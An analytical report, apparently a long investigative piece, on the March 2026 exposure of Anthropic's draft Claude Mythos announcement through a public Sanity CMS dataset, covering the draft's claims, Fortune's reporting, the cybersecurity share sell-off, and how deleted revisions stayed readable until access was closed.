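Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the materials "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". This is plausible, because a website's CMS doesn't need any of those things, and Fortune's articles mention none of them among the material that Pauwels and Paz reviewed. But outsiders can't confirm it for all 3,000 assets without a complete list.

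The statement is narrower than it may sound, because it leaves out Anthropic's employees and business plans. The parental-leave image concerned an employee, and the retreat PDF concerned a sales event. The company's phrase "early drafts" describes the Mythos post well, but it is an odd label for a PDF about a private event or an image that seems to have been for internal use.

### Mythos and Capybara

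The passages Fortune quoted from the draft post call the model Claude Mythos but also introduce "Capybara" as "a new name for a new tier of model". Nolan thought both names appeared to refer to the same underlying model. A reader could reasonably have taken Capybara for the tier and Mythos for the first model in it, just as Opus 4.6 is a model in the Opus tier.

According to The Decoder, the two versions of the draft that surfaced online differed only in the model's name, and Anthropic seemed to be choosing between Mythos and Capybara. In the Capybara version, somebody had changed the name in the title and body but not in the subtitle, which still read "Claude Mythos". Both versions said the name evoked "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", which is an odd reason to choose the name Capybara.

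The leftover subtitle suggests that the Mythos version came first. The Decoder's labels, v1 for Mythos and v2 for Capybara, suggest the same order, but they are weaker evidence. In the archived copy's source code, which iter.ca quotes, the Mythos text is in a variable named "V1", and whoever made the archive may have chosen that name.

Anthropic settled on the name Mythos. Its April announcement calls the model Claude Mythos Preview, refers to "Mythos-class models" and doesn't mention Capybara. A footnote gives a new explanation of the name, without the earlier reference to connective tissue. It traces the name to the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and to the "system of stories through which civilizations made sense of the world".

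Capybara seems to have been more than a passing idea, since Paz pointed to further evidence in Claude Code's leaked source code that it was an internal name. By then Fortune's articles had made the name Mythos public, which would have been a good reason to keep it. The announcement doesn't explain the choice, so whether the exposure influenced it is a guess.

### A new tier above Opus

The draft described the new tier as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". Anthropic kept the tier under the other name, Mythos. In June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) referred to a "Mythos-tier" model, and Anthropic still sells Opus models below that tier, according to its documentation.

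The claim that the model is "larger" cannot be checked. A language model's size usually means its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the June models, lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. The high price of Mythos Preview would fit a larger model, but a company can charge more for other reasons.

The draft also announced that Anthropic had finished training the model, which fits the dates reasonably well. The System Card says that Anthropic's staff began using a first early version on 24 February, and the draft was last edited on 13 March. The System Card also says that the early versions given to some staff and outside testers lacked some of the most effective later training, so training continued after they received them. The model may have been finished by 13 March, or the writer may have described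 what Anthropic expected to be true on launch day.

### Test scores against Opus 4.6

According to the draft, the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in software coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic published its comparison in the System Card on 7 April, and most of it supports the claim.

The clearest result is in coding, where Mythos Preview solved 77.8% of SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.6 solved 53.4%. SWE-bench Pro consists of real software problems that often require changes to several files. For cybersecurity, Anthropic used CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, so the newer model failed about half as often.

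The gap in academic reasoning depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%. Few people would call that difference dramatic, although a score above 90% leaves little room for improvement. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for high-school students, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The draft's wording can't have been based on that result, because the contest took place on 21 and 22 March, after the last edit.

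Anthropic ran these tests itself. For the Olympiad, it used three AI models as judges, two of them its own, and acknowledges that this could have favoured Mythos Preview. It took the lowest score any judge gave, and the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. A small bias among the judges could not explain a 55-percentage-point difference.

### The cost of running the model

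The draft warned that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be expensive for customers too. It added that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

The prices that Anthropic charged customers bear out the second part of the warning. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Who could use it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
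| Claude Opus 4.6 | General public | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Participants in Project Glasswing | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | General public | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Approved participants in Project Glasswing | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the latest version | General public | $8 | $40 |

Prices per token can exaggerate the difference in cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task in its best run, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token but used about a fifth as many, so a customer would have paid roughly the same for either model, ignoring differences in the mix of input and output. Anthropic reported this token saving only for BrowseComp, so it may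 not apply to other work.

By June, the price had fallen by 60%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows a further cut. These cuts are consistent with Anthropic having kept its promise about efficiency, but it could also have accepted a smaller profit. Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends to run a model.

Capacity still appeared tight in June. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers' plans would include Fable 5 only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay for usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. The Decoder noted that the new models counted double towards subscribers' usage.

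### The cybersecurity warning

The draft used its strongest language about hacking. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models able to exploit security flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic wanted to understand these risks before a release and share what it learned with the people who protect computer systems.

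*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Anthropic's models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. However, according to the System Card, the test environment lacked Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an attack to one part of the browser, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed both.

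A lead over "any other AI model" is harder to establish, because it requires comparisons with other companies' products. The best evidence comes from outside testers, who gave an early version of the model a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack, which no other leading model had done before. But it failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

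*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, questioned how much the public could conclude from Anthropic's examples. Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This weakens the claim that Mythos was "far ahead", though how much depends on Aisle's method. If Aisle started with the code where Anthropic had already found a flaw, its models had a much easier task than searching a whole program.

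The prediction of a wave of similar models soon looked sound. By 17 April, when Schneier and Lie's essay appeared on Schneier's site, OpenAI had announced its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also considered too dangerous for general release.

There is good evidence that defenders struggled to keep up, at least with repairs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. By early June, the first participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. These figures measure how quickly friendly users found flaws, not how often criminals exploited them, so they support only part of the warning.

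Anthropic was more optimistic about the long run in April than in the draft passages Fortune quoted. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to eventually benefit defenders more than attackers, after a difficult transition in which attackers might have the advantage. Fortune quoted only a few sentences of the draft's discussion, and the rest may have made the same point.

### Early access for defenders

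The draft described a plan to give organisations early access and "a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases". Anthropic carried this out through Project Glasswing, which it announced with Mythos Preview on 7 April. Eleven partners joined Anthropic at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. Its terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also published its test results, as promised, but withheld details of unfixed flaws.

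Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. This is consistent with the company's statement to Fortune on 26 March that early-access customers were testing a new model.

According to The Decoder, the draft said that Anthropic would gradually open access through its API and wanted to make the model more efficient before a general release. In April, the company wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before a wider release, it now wanted better systems for detecting and blocking the most dangerous outputs. This was a shift in emphasis, since the draft was already cautious about hacking, but a customer reading the draft would have expected to get the model eventually.

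Mythos Preview never went on general sale. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved Glasswing participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 includes *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and can refuse them. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that these safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, then restored it.

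Whether the head start was long enough depends on when an organisation joined. The first participants had at least nine weeks before the public could use a model of this class. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. Those organisations had to rely on Fable 5's safeguards for most of the protection that extra time would have given them.

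Fortune did not report the publication date given in the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on schedule or changed its plans after the exposure.

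## How Fortune checked the documents and reported them

Nolan reviewed the files, asked for an expert opinion on them, and told Anthropic on Thursday 26 March that outsiders could read them. Anthropic closed the data store to the public and answered her questions before Fortune published her two articles at 10:25 and 10:27 that night, New York time. Fortune did not say what time it contacted Anthropic, but the company had less than a day to respond, and perhaps only a few hours.

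### Two articles, two minutes apart

The 10:25 article led with the security lapse. Its headline mentioned both the unreleased model and the chief executives' retreat, and much of the text explained how the CMS had let outsiders in. In the first sentence of the 10:27 article, Nolan reported that Anthropic said it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. She first discussed the draft post in the fourth paragraph.

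Fortune and its experts had read files from the data store without logging in, so they could show for themselves that it was open. They had to rely on Anthropic's word that the model existed and that it was any good.

Fortune did credit Nolan with discovering the data store, though not in either of these articles. *Anthropic accidentally leaked details of a new AI model* (Edwards, 2026), the magazine's newsletter the next morning, described a breach "discovered by Fortune's Bea Nolan". This is better evidence than Quartz's similar wording, because an editor at her own magazine probably knew where the story came from. But Edwards may have been using the word loosely, since a few lines later he also described Nolan as "discovering" what she had read in the draft.

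### What showed the draft post to be genuine

Fortune had a document in the same system that supplied Anthropic's website. This was much better evidence than a screenshot, which would have been easy to forge. Anyone can read a public dataset, but adding a document to it requires a login or a token, so an outsider could not simply have planted the text. An employee or an intruder with a stolen password could have, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

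Nolan also had more than one person examine the material. If Paz and Pauwels each fetched their own copy, neither depended on a file that someone else might have altered.

The document was structured web-page data with headings and a date, which helped a little in checking it. Nolan took this format as a sign of a planned product launch. The format is better evidence of the text's purpose than of who wrote it, because anyone who has seen one such record can imitate it.

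In its reply, Anthropic called the material its own early drafts and did not suggest that any of it was fake, which removed most of the remaining doubt about its authenticity.

Fortune had vouched only for the document it had seen, so the copies that soon circulated online needed a separate check. The iter.ca author began investigating mainly to find out whether the leak was real, and retrieved the post from Anthropic's own CMS without relying on Fortune or the company's press office.

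### What Anthropic confirmed and what only the draft claimed

Anthropic acknowledged that the draft was genuine, but its spokesperson confirmed much less about the model than the draft contained.

| Subject | Anthropic's spokesperson, 26 March | The draft post |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | "Developing" it, with early-access customers testing it | Training finished |
| Ability | "A step change" and "the most capable we've built to date" | "By far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" |
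| Strengths | "Meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 |
| Caution about release | "Deliberate", because of the "strength of its capabilities" | Extra caution, because hackers could use such models |
| Name and tier | Not mentioned | Mythos and Capybara, in a new tier above Opus |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Very expensive to run |

The spokesperson was also speaking for the company selling the model. The statement confirmed that Anthropic had a new model and thought highly of it, but no one outside the company had published a test of it.

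Nolan distinguished the draft's contents from the spokesperson's statements, but several outlets that retold her story confused them. Quartz reported that the company had confirmed testing a model called "Claude Mythos". MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reported that a spokesperson had acknowledged the name and said training was complete. It also misidentified Pauwels as a Fortune researcher. The newsletter Natural20 made the opposite mistake and attributed the phrase "a step change" to the draft, although Nolan got it from the spokesperson.

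The most consequential slip concerned the word "unprecedented". Nolan wrote that, according to the draft, the company believed the model "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks". She did not present those words as a quotation, and none of the sentences she quoted from the draft contains "unprecedented". By the next day, PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, presented the phrase as a quotation from the draft. The phrase may have been Nolan's summary, and a fair one given how alarming the passages she quoted are, but readers could have taken it for Anthropic's exact words.

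### Telling the owner first

Security researchers who find a flaw usually practice *coordinated disclosure*, which means they tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers, normally allows 45 days.

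Fortune allowed less than one day, much less than those figures, but this mostly wasn't hasty because Anthropic only had to change the access to its own data store. The longer deadlines give a software maker time to write a fix, test it and get it to customers, who may take weeks to install it. The main aim of coordinated disclosure is for the owner to close the hole before attackers can read about it, and as far as Fortune could tell, Anthropic had done that.

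The repair was incomplete because the post's earlier versions were still readable. If Fortune had waited longer to publish, Anthropic might have had time to notice this. But Fortune did not name the CMS or print the data store's address, so its articles gave readers no direct route to the material that was still exposed. The raw copy that M1Astra put online revealed far more because it included the query.

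The iter.ca author followed the researchers' practice more closely. He privately told Anthropic about the remaining access and published the technical details the following week, after the company had closed it. He could wait because he wasn't competing for the news, whereas Fortune had labelled both its articles "exclusive" and at least one other person already seems to have had the text.

Those deadlines apply to the flaw, but Fortune also published what it had found inside. Researchers' norms are much stricter about that. Under the model policy that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal departments, researchers who come across sensitive data, including trade secrets, must stop, report it and disclose it to no one else. The policy covers tests of government systems and did not bind Fortune, but a researcher who had treated Anthropic's files as Fortune did would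 have broken it.

### Whether the contents were fair to publish

Journalists work to different rules, because publishing what an organisation would prefer to keep quiet is often the point of the job. Even so, the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States warns that legal access to information does not by itself justify publishing it. Fortune therefore needed a good reason to report what the documents contained, beyond the fact that they were publicly accessible.

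The draft warned that models like Mythos would help hackers outpace defenders, and some customers were already using Mythos. Banks, hospitals and software makers outside that group had an obvious interest in knowing about the risk. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Axios report that by early April Anthropic had privately warned senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. It is hard to defend letting only officials and selected customers know about such a risk before the launch.

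The lapse was also newsworthy because a company that asks to be trusted with dangerous technology had left its plans where anyone could read them. No customer data was involved, so the company might never have disclosed it publicly.

One argument against publishing is that the text was unfinished. Companies revise drafts because early versions contain unchecked claims, and Anthropic had not yet settled on a name. Another is that Anthropic intended to tell the public anyway. It announced Mythos Preview twelve days after Fortune's report, with test results and a programme for defenders, so Fortune's readers got the warning less than two weeks earlier and without that help. Rivals also learned what Anthropic had built and how it planned to sell it.

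Fortune quoted selected passages, labelled them as a draft, and included Anthropic's response. Those objections would be strong if it had instead printed the whole draft as fact. The twelve days look short only in hindsight, since nobody at Fortune could be sure when the launch would come. Fortune was right to report on the model and the lapse.

Reporting the retreat is harder to justify, because the public gains little from knowing that European chief executives will meet Dario Amodei at a country house, and advance notice of such a gathering carries some risk. Fortune withheld the names of the hotel and the employee on parental leave, but it could have made its point about the lapse with less detail.

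### The fall in cybersecurity shares

Fortune's articles appeared after the US stock market had closed on Thursday, so investors first traded on them on Friday 27 March. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell that day. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each dropped about 6%, Okta and Netskope more than 7%, and Tenable 9%, according to CNBC figures reproduced in the newsletter post *Threat Inflation*. The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many such companies, lost 4.5%.

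Other reports give somewhat different numbers, partly because they recorded prices at different times of day. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, writing for the business site Oninvest and citing Bloomberg, reported that CrowdStrike was down 7.8% at its lowest point and 6.3% later. A rival fund, the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, was down 6.1%.

The leak cannot account for all of this, because almost everything fell that day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026) recorded losses of 1.7% for the S&P 500 index of large companies and 2.1% for the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite. Investors feared that the war with Iran would keep oil and gas off the market and push up prices. The S&P 500 had lost about as much on Thursday, before Fortune published. If cybersecurity shares would otherwise have fallen as much as the Nasdaq, a little under half of the iShares fund's loss was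 unrelated to Anthropic.

Fortune's report probably caused the rest of the slump. CrowdStrike fell about three times as far as the S&P 500, and Bloomberg and CNBC both linked the slump to the report. Tenable fell furthest, which fits that explanation, because it helps customers find and manage known weaknesses, the work an AI model good at finding flaws could most easily take over.

But investors were already nervous. According to Bloomberg's figures, Friday's fall left the Global X fund more than 20% down for the year, so it must already have been down roughly 15%. Cybersecurity shares had also dropped in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws. Fortune's report confirmed an existing fear, which may be why a few quoted sentences about an untested model had such an effect.

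Many analysts thought the market had reacted in the wrong direction. *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (Sharecast News, 2026) cited a note from the bank Berenberg that distinguished tools that help programmers write safer code from products that protect computers and networks while they run. Berenberg estimated that the first group, which includes Claude Code Security, made up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. It accepted that the news was bad for Tenable and a few similar companies but called the wider sell-off "harsh". Joe Taigai, a fund manager, asked why a new threat would not send customers to the best security companies. His funds owned shares in several of them, so he had a financial interest in their success.

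Taigai's question shows a confusion behind the sell-off. If Mythos made hackers more dangerous, companies would need more protection. Security firms would lose business only if Mythos also replaced their products, and Fortune's articles gave much less evidence for that than for the danger from hackers.

Later share prices have supported the analysts' view. Privette's *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026) followed 13 large cybersecurity companies through the year. Their shares were down 25.6% at one point in April, after Anthropic had officially announced Mythos, but by 2 November they were up 64.4%, against 10.0% for the S&P 500. Privette cautions that his charts show the timing of events and do not prove what caused them. However, BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported in June that the Mythos announcement had lifted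 demand for security software, even though CrowdStrike's forecasts disappointed investors that day.

### Whether Anthropic leaked the post on purpose

The leak made headlines and moved share prices, and to some people it looked like advertising. On the day of the sell-off, XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) offered three explanations for why the public had learned of such a powerful tool through a leak. Either Anthropic could not use its own tools effectively, or the tools were weaker than it claimed, or it had leaked the post deliberately to improve sentiment towards AI, which the broker thought was losing the competition for investors' money.

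XTB cited no evidence for the third explanation beyond the motive. Its list also left out the most ordinary explanation, that an employee left a website setting unchanged, which can happen even at a company with an excellent AI model.

Anthropic did have a motive to stage the leak. Oreskovic noted in his newsletter on 27 March that the company was exploring a sale of shares to the public later in the year, and a reputation for having the most powerful model would help with that. The draft also read like a finished advertisement. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but he did not accuse Anthropic of staging the leak.

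Gizmodo saw "little reason to believe" that Anthropic had left the material out for someone to find, and called the oversight embarrassing. But it also said the episode fit a pattern of AI companies stressing a model's dangers to show how capable it is. Anthropic could benefit from a leak it hadn't planned, and its spokesperson used the opportunity to praise the model.

The contents of the leak are the best evidence that it wasn't planned. Someone staging a leak would need only one good document, but Anthropic also exposed thousands of leftover pictures, an image about an employee's parental leave and details of an event its chief executive would attend, none of which made Mythos look better. The two versions of the post, one with the wrong name still in its subtitle, look like work in progress. A publicist could have added that mistake to make the leak convincing, but wouldn't have needed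 to add the parental-leave image.

The timing was also poor for a company seeking coverage. The post was last edited thirteen days before the story broke, and Anthropic could have called a reporter on the first of those days. The story then broke on the same evening as a court victory, when a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on the company. The ban rested on the Pentagon's view that Anthropic's technology was a supply-chain risk, so advertising a careless security lapse would not have helped in that dispute.

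Leaking the drafts on purpose would also have been a strange way to promote Project Glasswing, because it risked annoying Anthropic's partners. CrowdStrike lost about 6% of its market value on 27 March, and eleven days later Anthropic announced it as one of the project's participants.

Five days after the first story, Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code. Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson who blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error". This second leak is very hard to explain as publicity, because it exposed the workings of a popular product to competitors. It also makes it more believable that the first leak was an accident, since it shows that Anthropic was capable of such mistakes.

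The second leak led some people to suspect sabotage. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, an online forum discussion, one participant counted three leaks within weeks, including an earlier internal memo, and wondered whether the cause was overworked staff or "enemy action". Another thought it was probably coincidence and pointed out how easily files can end up in a software package by accident. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence of sabotage. The website leak came through a CMS and the Claude Code leak through the packaging of a program, so a single saboteur would have had to interfere with both.

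## How access was closed, and why deleting the draft post was not enough

Anthropic needed two repairs to close the data store. It made the first on Thursday 26 March, after Fortune alerted the company, and the second overnight, after the iter.ca author reported that the deleted Mythos post was still readable in Anthropic's CMS.

### Two descriptions of the first repair

Nolan wrote in Fortune that, after Anthropic's first repair, outsiders could no longer query the collection or get documents out of it. In her other article, she wrote that the company "took steps to secure the data", but neither article describes those steps.

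According to iter.ca, a request for the Mythos post failed, presumably because Anthropic had deleted it. But a request that also specified a version or a time returned the text. iter.ca also reports that Claude could still fetch the content behind the website's other pages without logging in.

Read literally, the two accounts can't both describe the same moment. If the public could no longer retrieve documents, Claude should have got nothing. Anthropic also can't yet have made the dataset private, because the iter.ca author had no login. According to Sanity's *History*, a reference page last updated in January 2026, retrieving old versions of a document from a private dataset required one.

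Both accounts could still be right if Fortune meant only the sensitive documents. If Anthropic deleted the Mythos post and a few other items, and Fortune then repeated its earlier searches, the searches would have found nothing, and Nolan could fairly have concluded that the public had lost access. Nolan didn't mention a check, so Fortune may also have relied on Anthropic's assurance.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been working in stages, and the iter.ca author looked after it deleted the post but before it closed the dataset. Fortune's description would then have been slightly premature. The first explanation seems more likely, because the iter.ca author credits the later closure to a warning email. Either way, Fortune's wording overstated what Anthropic had done when the author looked.

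### How Sanity keeps old versions

Deleting a document in Sanity removes only its current version. While someone types, Sanity's editing tool sends small changes to the server so that colleagues can see them immediately. According to Sanity's *History experience*, the server stores each change as a *transaction*, which records what changed, when, and which user changed it. These transactions form the document's revision history. By replaying them in order, the server can rebuild the document as it stood at any point.

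Suppose an editor publishes an announcement on Monday, corrects a price on Tuesday and deletes the document on Wednesday. The system records the deletion as one more transaction at the end of the list. On Thursday, an ordinary request for the announcement finds nothing, but a request for Monday's version returns the wrong price and a request for Tuesday's returns the right one. A third kind of request returns the last version before deletion, without requiring a date.

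Sanity's *Find and restore deleted documents* explains how staff can use this history to recover work deleted by mistake, and advises them to act quickly because the history expires. Sanity keeps it for 3 days on the free plan, 90 days on the middle plan and 365 days on the enterprise plan, unless an enterprise customer arranges a different period. Every day, Sanity permanently deletes transactions older than the limit and merges the revisions they recorded into one.

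The limit exists for privacy reasons. According to Sanity's *Introducing History API & Experience*, the company kept every change from its public launch in autumn 2017 until spring 2018, when it had to build a way to delete them to comply with the European Union's data protection law. A year is a short retention period for privacy purposes, but it is very long for a company trying to withdraw a secret announcement. If Anthropic has the enterprise plan with the usual retention period, the versions saved on 13 March 2026 will remain until about 13 March 2027.

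Keeping old versions would have done no harm if only staff could read them, but Sanity applies a document's current access rule to its whole history. Anyone who can read the document today can also read every earlier version. This sensibly stops people who have lost access to a document from reading its old versions, but in a public dataset it lets everyone read them.

A deleted document has no current version, but the iter.ca result suggests that Sanity still used the dataset's setting and the document's ID to determine who could read its history. If so, the public could still read the Mythos post's history after it was deleted, because the dataset was public and the post's ID had no dot. In that case, "unpublishing" the post, which turns it back into a draft, would probably have failed too, because the old published versions would have kept the ID without the draft prefix.

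The iter.ca author concluded that anyone could read "all revisions of all posts" in Anthropic's CMS. This is probably slightly overstated, because a true draft has its own ID containing a dot, so Sanity's rule should have kept its history private too. But strangers could have read every version Anthropic had published in the CMS, including versions of posts it had corrected or withdrawn.

Anyone requesting a deleted document's history would have needed its ID. The iter.ca author had the Mythos post's ID from M1Astra's archived copy. Sanity's current guide also describes a request that lists recent changes across a whole dataset, including deletions, without needing IDs. If that request had worked for strangers in March, deleting the sensitive documents would have drawn attention to them, because the list would have shown what Anthropic had just removed. But the January documentation describes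 only requests for the histories of documents whose IDs the user supplies, and the iter.ca author doesn't mention trying the dataset-wide request.

### What a purge would have done

Customers cannot turn off this access to old versions, as the iter.ca author suspected, but they can destroy the versions themselves. If a developer adds an instruction called *purge* when deleting a document, Sanity immediately removes the document's whole history. The release notes in Sanity's *Transactions* date this option to March 2023, so it existed when Anthropic deleted the post.

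A purge is hard to do in a hurry. Sanity's *Document mutation patterns* explains that it requires a permission that none of the standard roles include, so even an administrator who tries it gets an error. The customer must first create a custom role through an API, because the ordinary role editor doesn't offer the permission, and only enterprise customers can create custom roles. Sanity's *Mutation API reference* has the same warning. An older page, Sanity's *Mutations*, describes the purge without mentioning the permission, so it is unclear whether an Anthropic administrator would have gotten this error in March or found the requirement documented.

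The options differ as follows for a document like the Mythos post.

| Action | Who can read the current text | Who can read earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion, with the dataset still public | Nobody | Anyone, until the retention period ends |
| Deletion with a purge, with the dataset still public | Nobody | Nobody |
| No deletion, but the dataset made private | Logged-in users and programs with a suitable token | The same people and programs |

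According to Sanity's *Data retention policy*, even after a purge the company keeps any document ID that a customer chose until the customer deletes the entire dataset. It therefore strongly recommends that IDs never contain sensitive data. The Mythos post's ID included the model's name, contrary to that advice. Nothing suggests that outsiders could have looked up the ID after a purge, but a neutral ID would have been safer from the start.

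A purge would also have destroyed the transactions, which show which user created and published the post, and when. Anthropic would want this information to work out how the mistake happened. Making the dataset private protects the text and keeps the evidence.

### The second repair

The iter.ca author emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March and had a reply nine minutes later. By the time the author woke up, Anthropic had disabled all unauthenticated access through the Sanity API. The post doesn't include the time of that change. It also doesn't include a time zone for the email, which may have come before or after Fortune's articles.

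This repair worked where the deletion had failed because it restricted who could access the content. Ordinary queries, old versions and the stream of live changes all now required a login or token, so Anthropic no longer had to find and remove every sensitive item among thousands of leftover banners.

Anthropic has not explained why it didn't do this first. The iter.ca article assumes that the company believed the deletion had solved the problem, which is plausible, since most people expect a deleted document to be gone. Anthropic may also have worried about breaking its website, if the web server was reading the dataset without a token. Anyone with editing rights could delete a post at once. In that case, deleting the post was a reasonable emergency measure, but it was not enough on its own.

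Anthropic also has not disclosed whether anyone else read the old versions before the second repair. People had less than a day to do so, and few would have thought to look. But anyone who knew Sanity and had seen M1Astra's copy had most of what they needed to find them.

### A later change in Sanity's documentation

Sanity has since changed what it tells customers about access to old versions of documents. In April 2024, Sanity's *History* stated that a user must log in if the document is in a private dataset, which implies that documents in public datasets required no login. That sentence was still there in January 2026 and on 28 April, a month after the exposure. By September 2026, Sanity's *History API reference* had a new first line: "All requests must be authenticated."

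If Sanity's system now works that way, the method that exposed the deleted Mythos post would fail today, even on a public dataset. The change would not have stopped Fortune from reading the post before Anthropic deleted it, because that took only an ordinary query, which Sanity still answers without a token if the dataset is public.

The new line may not reflect a change in the system, though. The September page keeps the old sentence about private datasets, which would be unnecessary if every request needed a login. It also still says that history requests behave like ordinary document requests, which don't need a login for public datasets. Sanity uses the identical line on its page about editing documents, where a login has always made sense, so a writer may have copied a standard heading and its first sentence. The examples aren't evidence either way, because they included an access token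 even when the text did not require one for public datasets. A developer could settle the question by deleting a test document from a public dataset and requesting its history without a token.

It is also unclear exactly when the wording changed between 28 April and September. Sanity's summaries of its documentation updates don't narrow this down, because neither *New blueprints and search docs, smarter search with learn content* (2026), from 29 May, nor *New Activity Log and Blueprints docs, improved access tutorials* (2026), from 16 July, mentions the change. The Mythos exposure may have prompted it, but no source connects them, and the gap of at least a month gives the idea little support.

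### Files and copies that remained out of reach

Making the dataset private did not block access to the files stored with it. Sanity delivers those files through a *content delivery network* (CDN), a set of servers around the world that keep copies of files close to readers, and the private setting doesn't apply there. If somebody had saved the address of the retreat PDF on Thursday afternoon, they could still have opened the file on Friday unless Anthropic had also deleted it.

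Deleting the PDF might not have been enough either. Sanity's *Asset CDN* explains that when someone first requests a file, the network stores a copy on a server near that person. Sanity keeps these copies "indefinitely" and clears them only when a customer deletes the whole dataset or project, although the data retention statement refers instead to a "configured expiry time" without giving its length. So by opening the PDF to check it, Fortune or one of its experts may have created a copy that outlived the original. The network can't store copies of images larger than 10 megabytes.

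Anthropic's own proxy could also have kept copies of deleted files. Sanity warns customers who run a proxy that deleting a file from Sanity doesn't remove it from the proxy's cache, which they have to clear themselves. Outsiders can't see how long Anthropic's proxy keeps files or whether anyone cleared it on 26 March.

Sanity gives a clearer limit for files in its separate Media Library, which may stay accessible for up to 30 days after being made private. If Anthropic had any sensitive files there and made them private on 26 March, anyone with their addresses might have been able to open them until 25 April. Sanity recommends making such files private before uploading them, but this doesn't help with files that have already been public.

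Changing the settings could not remove copies that people had already saved. Fortune and its experts had read the documents, M1Astra's copy was online, and by the next day The Decoder had described both the Mythos and the Capybara versions of the draft. The second fix therefore did little to protect the announcement, but it was still worth making to protect the other unpublished material, which far fewer people had seen.

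The passages that Fortune quoted use the name Capybara in the body text, while M1Astra's copy contains the Mythos version. These may have been two separate documents in the data store. That is the simpler explanation, since a team choosing between names might well want to see both pages. But they may have been two revisions of the same document. In that case, somebody either used the revision history, as the iter.ca author did, or had read the data store before the last edit on 13 March.

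## Similar exposures, and the safeguards that would have stopped this one

On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune's report on the data store, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The code ran to about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error both times. The two accidents happened in different ways, though commentators soon treated them as one story, and most of the safeguards that would have protected the Mythos post would not have protected the code.

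### The Claude Code release

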